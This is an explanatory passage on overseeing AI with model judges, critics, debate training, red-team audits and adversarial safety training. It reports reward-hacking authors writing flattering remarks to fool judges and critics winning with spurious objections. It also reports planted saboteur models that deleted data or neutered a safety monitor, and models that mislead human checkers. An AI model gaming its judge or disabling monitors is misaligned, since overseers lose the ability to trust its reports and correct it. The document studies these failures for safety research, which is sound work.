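A user can reduce the influence of the author's answer by asking for an unlabeled case for each option before learning which one the author chose. They should first write down their own answer and confidence, so they can see whether the arguments changed their mind. If they are still unsure after reading both sides, they should treat the question as open.

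A model judge suits large numbers of similar cases, but only after a test on cases with known answers. The test should compare the judge's verdicts with and without the critic, and count right and wrong answers separately. A few dozen cases may not be enough, because even Sonnet 4's drop of about six points over what appear to be 190 judgements could have been chance.

If several people or models are available to judge, the user should collect their verdicts separately and count them before any discussion. Models on a panel should come from different families. If they disagree, the user should look at why instead of asking for a consensus.

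## Using the verdict to train the models

When the verdict is used as a reward, the author learns to write what the judge accepts, and the critic learns to write what makes the judge reject the author's work. Either can improve at this without getting better at the task. In the file program example, the author could learn to write safer path checks, or it could learn to put reassuring comments above unsafe ones.

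In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the reward, instead of a person or an answer key. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. When a judge sets the reward, judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, and training reinforces it every time it works.

Let *r* be the share of the judge's votes that go to the author. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2026, the rewards were

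author's reward = *r*

critic's reward = 1 − *r*

In the earlier file program example, *r* was 6/8, so the author got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If a stronger critique changes two of those six votes, each side gets 0.5. Neither formula depends on whether the program is safe, so the author gets as much for an unsafe program with six votes as for a safe one.

Suppose an author gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It accepts 54 + 12 = 66 answers. If the author learns to solve five more problems, the judge accepts 69. If the author instead learns a confident phrase that makes the judge accept 60% of wrong answers, the judge accepts 78, so training will favour the phrase.

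A critic that exposes wrong answers can bring their acceptance rate back down to 30%, and the phrase then adds no reward. But the critic is also rewarded when the judge rejects right answers. If it learns a trick that cuts the acceptance rate of right answers from 90% to 60%, it wins 18 more debates without finding any faults.

### More convincing without being more correct

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested training without a critic. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without an answer key. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

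Accuracy was this low because Zhou had the model answer without its usual reasoning. With reasoning allowed, on a related set of questions, accuracy started at 84% and the judge's approval rate exceeded it by only 8.6 points after training. If *a* is the author's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers it rejects, then

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

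The gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. An author that is right 95% of the time can inflate its approval rate by at most five percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can inflate it by up to 80. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the author usually gets wrong.

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and changed nothing else, the gap barely moved and accuracy rose by about three points. This suggests that rewarding the judge's approval probably caused the inflation. With Gemma-3-12B as both author and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

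The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. These figures come from the run in which the panel of three was hardest to fool.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the author's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

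Training with the unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, which wasn't on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%. A panel drawn from different model families is harder to fool at first, but training can produce answers that fool all of its members.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the author's worked much better. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could see the author's answer throughout. When the prompt instead told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the author's if uncertain, it accepted 72%. Zhou concludes that the author's answer had been influencing the judge's calculation.

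This remedy requires a judge that can do the task. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these questions on its own. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped the larger judges but hurt one with 1.7 billion parameters, because its solutions were mostly wrong. The judge also needs an answer it can compare exactly. For long programs, this is as much of an obstacle here as it is in majority voting.

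### An early success with hidden stories

A critic might supply what such a judge lacks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first experiment to show that debate training can improve a judge's verdicts. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argued over questions about stories from QuALITY, one assigned the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the passages of each story that the debaters quoted.

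After the debaters were trained to win, the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by about four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge unopposed produced no such gain. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultant mostly repeated its earlier quotations.

Most of the benefit of debate came from the judge reading a case for each answer, and rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading speeches for both answers by consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, and 68% with only one consultant.

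Arnesen and colleagues assigned the models their answers, so the training could only change how well the models argued for them. It couldn't teach a model to give right answers more often, which is the purpose of debate training.

### Training the author and critic together

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that in 2026 on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

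The experiment compared three sources of reward. In the RLAIF baseline, the judge read the author's solution and voted. In the debate, the judge also read a critique. In the third, an answer key replaced the judge, which gives an approximate upper limit on what training could achieve. The other two used the answer key only to measure the results.

To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

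(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of them along with 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.73. If the judge later accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the author's reward rises by a quarter, but the coefficient falls to 0.34.

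Similarly, in the baseline, the author's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Accuracy with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critique | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

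Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the answer key ((74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6)). The peaks come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

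How accuracy changed after each peak matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall or when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the author.

### What the models learned to do

Without a critic, the author learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also asserted its answers with great confidence and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

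In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The author noted that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might remain and answered 2⁷ = 128. It wrongly assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, when that letter could also arrive later or already be finished. If *k* earlier letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities, which gives 704 in total. The author added in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge could follow the argument easily, and the judge voted for the solution.

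When training included a critic, the author used fewer of these tricks but still took mathematical shortcuts. The critic often correctly pointed out steps that the author had skipped. In one debate, the author found the minimum of an expression by giving one quantity a value that no positive numbers could produce. The critic identified that step in under 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer.

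But the critic also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Training on 1 − *r* produced the same behaviour whether the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against every solution.

Kenton and colleagues also report that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. They don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself, since they discard the critic after training and keep only the author's first response. But a user who wants advice about a program needs a good reviewer, and a critic that has learned to attack sound work could be a poor one even if it helped to train a good author.

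### Limits on the critic and help for a weak judge

The results above depended on limiting the critic's visible message to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for exceeding the limit. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured verbose arguments, and the author's accuracy collapsed.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the author must write a solution that survives any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle fault. For example, the critic might need more than 150 words to support a claim that the file program corrupts its records under heavy load.

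Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the author hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the author reply to it helped more. With the reply, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critic alone. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

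The extra turn didn't make the debates more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the author of misreading the problem, and the author's replies contained accusations and words in capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the author's reply.

In a further test, the author's prompt included an instruction to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. This is a mild test, since a model that learned a harmful goal in training may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

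### Shared weights and a frozen critic

The critic helped despite sharing weights with the author, which suggests that opposed rewards can discourage tricks even when both sides have the same knowledge. The experiments didn't measure the errors that both roles shared, and the author can keep earning rewards for those errors whenever the judge also misses them.

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics with fixed weights, using models they accessed through an API. In these preliminary runs, debate did no better than the baseline without a critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the author. A critic from outside the training may be more independent, but a fixed one can't adapt when the author finds a style of argument it can't answer. The paper doesn't name these models or give detailed results, so the failure could have had another cause, such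 as a poor choice of critic.

Training a model to criticise is hard even when the correct answers are known. When the researchers rewarded a critic simply for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well, but it improved slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict. The critic could often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge voted erratically or seldom changed its verdict.

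### A rising author and a failing judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained an author and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The author's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

An author can improve under these conditions because its training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge starts by accepting 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's tricks reduce these figures to 50% and 10%. The judge now rejects half of the right answers, but a right answer is still 40 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. If the critic gets both figures down to 10%, the author can no longer learn from the verdicts because right and wrong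 answers are rewarded equally. Well before then, the judge would be rejecting too many right answers for a user to rely on its verdicts.

Three differences between the experiments may explain why the judge held up in one and not in the other.

- **Task difficulty:** Wells and colleagues used problems that their model could already solve and judge almost perfectly, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to give it something to learn. When most solutions are right, a critic that must argue against them has few real faults to report. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and didn't need to restrict the reasoning.
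- **The judge:** A weak judge is easier to bluff. The judge that Kenton and colleagues weakened was also swayed by invented faults, and with only a critique to help it, its reliability declined much more than the normal judge's did.
- **Word limits:** The early runs without a limit at Google DeepMind also produced a critic that won by exploiting the judge.

The judge and the word limit are the best-supported explanations, because Kenton and colleagues changed them within their own experiments and got similar failures. They use task difficulty to explain a difference between two projects, but those projects also used different models and training methods. Word limits alone can't explain the results either. Without one, accuracy collapsed at Google DeepMind but rose in the other project despite the spurious critiques.

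### Selecting answers instead of training on them

Training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes imitate them by selecting among a model's answers. In best-of-*N* selection, a model writes several answers and the judge picks the one it rates highest. This shifts the output towards answers the judge rates highly without changing any weights. Zhou found that picking the judge's top-rated program out of 16 increased the gap between approval and real success from 20 points to 59, while the share that passed the software tests hardly changed.

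Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this method in 2026 to find out which parts of a debate make it effective. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique, which came to over 52,000 responses and cost about $500. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the answer in each exchange was right.

If the answers are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best) by the judge's score, and selection takes the best of *n* random draws, the answer with rank *k* wins with probability

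(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 answers, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Raising *n* substitutes for more training. The researchers could raise it only for the author, or also select the most damaging critiques.

On programming problems, selecting answers for the judge's approval without a critic made them less accurate. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect, and letting the author reply raised accuracy further. On formal proofs, the critic helped but the author's reply lowered accuracy. On grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Giving the author more room to think improved accuracy less than debate did on the programs and puzzles, but more on the proofs.

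Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference overall, but the main experiment covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment says it can't tell whether a stronger critic helps, harms or does nothing. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence against the conclusion that the critic must learn alongside the author.

Selection also differs from training because it chooses among answers to one question at a time, so the author can't discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. This difference may matter, because Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks spread easily. Judge rewards carried over from the training problems to unseen ones better than answer-key rewards did, and the difference grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. A fixed critic may therefore be enough for choosing among 50 existing answers but not for a long training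 run in which the author can refine one trick.

### Training on probabilities

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about QuALITY stories. In this form of debate, the critic gives probabilities for the author's subclaims. Larger commercial models ruled on the final subclaims. The author and critic started from the same weights but were trained as separate copies.

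The critic's reward for a subclaim was −(*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gave that the subclaim was true, and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. A critic that always assigns a probability of 50% scores −0.25, whether the subclaim is true or false. One that assigns 90% scores −0.01 when the subclaim is true and −0.81 when it is false. The author earned rewards for finding subclaims where the critic's probability was far from the truth and for reaching correct answers.

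Neither side learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities didn't reliably improve. The author's average reward stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. In a sample debate, the author's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the critic gave probabilities near 50%, even though it could read the story.

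Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. They also argue that small scale isn't the whole explanation, but their evidence for that is limited. They did most of the work with a one-billion-parameter model, and the largest model, with eight billion, trained for only 120 rounds. The debates were also shallow, and the rulings on the final subclaims were noisy.

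The experiment's rewards also differ from those in the theory. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, the critic's reward is the reverse of the author's, and the judge rules only on the last subclaim. Guan and Hou trained the critic directly on the truth of its subclaims, which should have made its task easier. The results show that small models can fail to learn the game even with that help. They don't show how a capable model would play it, and the experiment didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

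### Tasks without an answer key

Competition mathematics suits these experiments because researchers can check the final answer, but that check doesn't cover the reasoning. The judge in the Google DeepMind experiments also had to rule on the final answer alone. If it saw a faulty step, it still had to work out whether the answer was right anyway, which is harder than confirming the fault. A judge that ruled on the argument itself could reject the argument for that faulty step.

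Debate training is meant for tasks without an answer key, such as writing a program that is easy to maintain or choosing between research plans. People disagree about what counts as a good answer to such tasks, so a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. A critic would also have many more chances to win by quibbling over wording. None of the training experiments described here tested a task of this kind.

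Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will also keep models from developing harmful habits. A model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might learn to break rules in other situations, and a critic that exposed the tampering could prevent this. But their experiments measured accuracy, not whether training made the author more honest. They also note that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides try to win, so an author and critic that already shared a hidden goal could cooperate to fool the judge.

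It is also unclear how far the results apply to human judges. Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who checked their work. An article on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes part of that evidence. In one experiment on QuALITY questions, the model saw such short extracts from the stories that at least 86% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model that can't learn to answer correctly may learn to persuade instead. With a newer model and the errors corrected, training seemed to make the answers much more accurate. The article examined only that setting.

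For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking answers with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. This would reveal wrong answers that only the author's own judge accepts, but it wouldn't reliably reveal those that the stronger model also accepts. In Zhou's experiment, the larger Qwen3-14B accepted most of the wrong answers.

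## Testing the oversight with a red team and a blue team

Suppose a company's critic reviews 1,000 programs, flags 180 and passes the other 820. Nobody knows how many of the 820 contain faults, because finding out would take the work the critic was meant to save. The company can estimate the number by having a red team put known faults into some programs and a blue team look for them with the critic's help.

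The red team records where each fault is, and the blue team scores only when its finding matches that record, so a long and confident complaint about sound code earns nothing. In a critique or a debate, such a complaint might succeed, because a person or model has to judge whether the alleged fault is real and can be mistaken or wrongly persuaded.

### Running the exercise

1. The teams agree what counts as a find, how long the blue team has and what it may see. For the file program, a find might mean naming the faulty line and giving a request that the program mishandles. The blue team should have the same tools as the ordinary reviewers whose work it is meant to represent.
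2. The red team plants the faults and proves that each one is real. In one of the games that Engels ran, the altered program had to pass its original tests but give a wrong result for an input the red team named.
3. The red team leaves some programs free of planted faults. It should still make harmless edits to them, or the blue team may learn to recognise edited code instead of faulty code.
4. The blue team works blind. It doesn't know which programs have faults or how many there are, since a hint about the number can change how many it reports.
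5. A referee compares the findings with the red team's list. Someone also needs to look at the complaints that match nothing, because a few may describe real faults that nobody planted.
6. The teams repeat the exercise with new faults, since the blue team now knows the answers to the old ones.

### Reading the score

Suppose the red team puts one fault in each of 40 programs and the blue team finds 30 of them. Its recall is 75%, but 40 faults is a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of rates compatible with the result:

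(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.75, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Halving its width takes about four times as many faults. For example, finding 120 out of 160 would give 68% to 81%. The formula also treats the faults as separate cases, but a red team that plants the same path fault 40 times has tested the blue team on only one kind of fault.

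Clean programs are necessary because a blue team that flagged everything would find all 40 faults. Suppose there are also 40 clean programs and the blue team flags six of them, a false alarm rate of 15%. The company can now estimate what share of its 1,000 ordinary programs are faulty:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

The estimated share of faulty programs is (0.18 − 0.15) ÷ (0.75 − 0.15), or 5%. By that estimate, about 50 programs are faulty, and the critic has passed 12 or 13 of them. But six false alarms in 40 clean programs are also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 7%, which would raise the estimate to about 160 faulty programs, 40 of which passed. To get a usable estimate, a company may need to test the critic on more clean programs than faulty ones.

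### Keeping the teams apart

Independence here means the blue team gets nothing from the red team except the programs. If one session plants the faults and then looks for them, their locations are already in its context, so its recall doesn't measure how well it can find faults.

Using separate sessions of one model stops that leak, but both teams still fail to recognise the same faults. A model can deliberately plant only faults it recognises. If it believes that checking the first characters of a path is safe, it won't plant that check as the red team and would miss it as the blue team. The exercise then contains only faults the model understands, so the score is too high. People or a model from another family may plant some of the missing kinds.

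### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the red team plants the fault in a model's behaviour rather than in a program. Marks and colleagues proposed this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) to test whether an audit would catch a real problem. Their red team gave a model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The paper contrasts this with Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging exercise, where sending prompts and reading the replies wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models.

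Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a success rate from about 30% to 95%, and all four studied the same model. Skilled auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use models as auditors, since a model can start each run with no memory of the last.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes one such investigator that played the game designed by Marks and colleagues. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It succeeded in 13% of runs, mainly because it tended to stick to an early guess. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but something would still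 have to pick the right finding out of the ten. The developers had used this game while building the investigator, so the scores may be too high.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A commenter on the article pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, doing deliberately poor research and writing code only to pass its tests.

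### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* makes this kind of test larger and repeatable. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from conversations that showed it, and the others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Each copy then went through one of two kinds of training not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

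Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets added one more tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses, and another model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
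| A helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, an auditing system in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays it out with the target model, and a judge model assesses the result.

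The helpers succeeded by trying many varied prompts. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and ordinary chat rarely revealed it. When the helper made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four versions.

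Other tools did harm by distracting the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often. Models adjusted to be more honest admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. *Audit tools of the trade* warns in its full title that what an automated auditor can draw out may depend on the context it receives. Two exercises are therefore comparable only if the blue teams had the same briefing.

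*AuditBench* measures recall but not false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the scoring did not penalize the nine wrong guesses. The 896 runs with each tool covered only 14 behaviours, so each tool's score is precise for those behaviours but much less certain for others.

### An audit with clean models

A blind game at Anthropic in January 2026 did include clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the red team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. The team told a model to commit sabotage, collected the responses, removed the instruction and trained on what remained. Two other versions had extra training, but none in sabotage.

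An automated agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to classify the five models as sabotaging or clean, and he got all of them right. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing that. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each clean model.

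The agent's report and average scores revealed only one saboteur, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, that model's fix was to make the detection functions return empty lists. The agent had usually flagged the other two saboteurs' incriminating transcripts correctly, but its summary left them out, and they barely affected averages taken over so many conversations. Bowman found these two models by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a model refused an unauthorised request to deploy another model, but wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A user who reads only the overall verdict in a critic's long report could miss problems in the same way.

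The red team hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, which made the game easier. In another respect it was harder than a real audit, because the clean models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. There were only two clean models, so the results are almost no use for estimating the false alarm rate.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The interval of 60% to 86% allows for chance in a sample of 40, but not for the possibility that natural faults differ in kind from the red team's. Suppose the blue team finds 75% of faults of the kinds the red team thought of and 30% of other faults. If half of all natural faults are of other kinds, the blue team's recall in ordinary use is about 53%, which is below the interval.

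*AuditBench* shows how much the method of planting a behaviour can matter. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on one group of models and 22.2% on another, although both had the same 14 behaviours. The easier group had learned them from documents and the harder group from conversations, and the two groups were also trained differently against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future model with a real problem. They suspect that all their models may be too easy to audit, because such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal workings.

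A planted fault can also be harder than a natural one, especially if the red team keeps only faults that an existing critic sometimes misses, as the contractors did for CriticGPT. But natural faults were clearly harder in Tsui's experiments.

A red team can reduce the difference by using faults that the author model made and people later repaired. It would restore the faulty version of some programs and keep the repaired version of others as clean samples. This still leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

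### When the author is stronger than the overseer

A score from today's models may not hold when the author improves and the critic doesn't. Engels studied this by having 14 models play four games against one another. Most of them played both the overseer, which the paper calls the Guard, and its opponent, which it calls Houdini.

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and both debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a competition program and the Guard must say whether it has one. In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

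Each model received separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game, on the Elo scale used in chess. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is Houdini's, then

Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10ᵈ), where *d* = (*H* − *G*)/400

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Engels compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

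| Game | How ratings changed as general ability rose | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides rose, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate (TruthfulQA) | Judges rose, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides rose, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards rose, Houdinis stayed mostly level | 9.4% |

As the gap widens, the estimate for debate settles near 50%, the score a judge would get by tossing a coin. The other estimates generally fall further, so debate looks far better than the rest.

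The estimates assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step does. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides, and the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability but no better at the game. The Guard wins half the time if it faces this Houdini directly. With one model in between, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time. With two in between, each step succeeds 82% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 56% of the time.

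The models Engels used spanned only 274 points of general rating, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. All the models date from early 2025 or before. They were also deceiving under instruction, and a model trained to deceive might be better at it.

Stronger Houdinis won more often in Backdoor Code because more of their altered programs worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it, so the rise in wins is less alarming than it seems. The scoring also has a weakness, which is that a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, because Houdini wins only if the Guard fails to flag the program.

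### Training the two teams against each other

The same two roles can train a model to refuse harmful requests. The red team becomes an attacker that writes deceptive requests, and the blue team becomes a defender that answers them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both roles and neither role can read the other's private reasoning.

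The attacker starts with a plain request and disguises it. Half of the plain requests are harmful, and the rest are harmless but sound similar, such as a request for a program that reads public government files instead of deleting them. A separate classifier then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses reward based on whether its reply is harmful and, separately, on whether it refuses when it should. The attacker receives the opposite reward.

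If both amounts are 1, the defender's reward is:

| Defender's reply | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 2 | 0 |
| Gives a harmless answer | 0 | 2 |
| Gives a harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything would earn the maximum score if every request were harmful. When half the requests are harmless, it averages 1, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2. The harmless requests therefore serve the same purpose as clean programs in a review.

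Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's replies are safe for every request if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe reply scores less than zero. If any request drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would send that request, and the defender could then do better by always refusing. Actual training only approaches an equilibrium, and a reply counts as safe if the classifier accepts it.

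In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use separate models for the attacker and defender in a system called AdvGame. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted can't also be a safe defender, and that sharing weights may mix up the two aims. They also object to giving the two models exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker wins only if the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

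| | Debate training by Kenton and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the opponent writes | A critique of the answer | A disguised request | A disguised request |
| What the judge assesses | The answer, after reading the critique | The request and the reply | Two replies compared with each other |
| Rewards | Exactly opposed | Exactly opposed, apart from extra terms for format and for keeping the request's meaning | Conflicting but not exactly opposed |
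| Weights | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| What discourages constant rejection | Nothing in the critic's reward | Harmless requests | Harmless requests |

In a debate, the critic addresses the judge and can win by misleading it. Because an attacker addresses the defender instead, a trick usually has to work on the defender first. The defender can still learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer.

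### What separate models add

Paulus and colleagues tested several versions with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often the defender gave harmful answers to disguised requests from three collections.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with a learning method like Self-RedTeam's | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
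| AdvGame with a judge that scores each reply alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame with an attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame in full | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The full system does far better than Self-RedTeam, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of sharing weights. Much of the gain seems to come from having the judge compare two replies, since scores worsen sharply without that. Training the attacker also helps, but less.

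Liu and colleagues found that their attacker used more varied tactics when the defender trained alongside it. Against a fixed defender, 86% of attacks used a single tactic, but when both sides learned, no tactic exceeded 30%. Their method of training both, Self-RedTeam, cut harmful answers to WildJailbreak requests from 74% to 37% for Qwen2.5-14B. Training the defender on fixed attacks left the rate at 51%.

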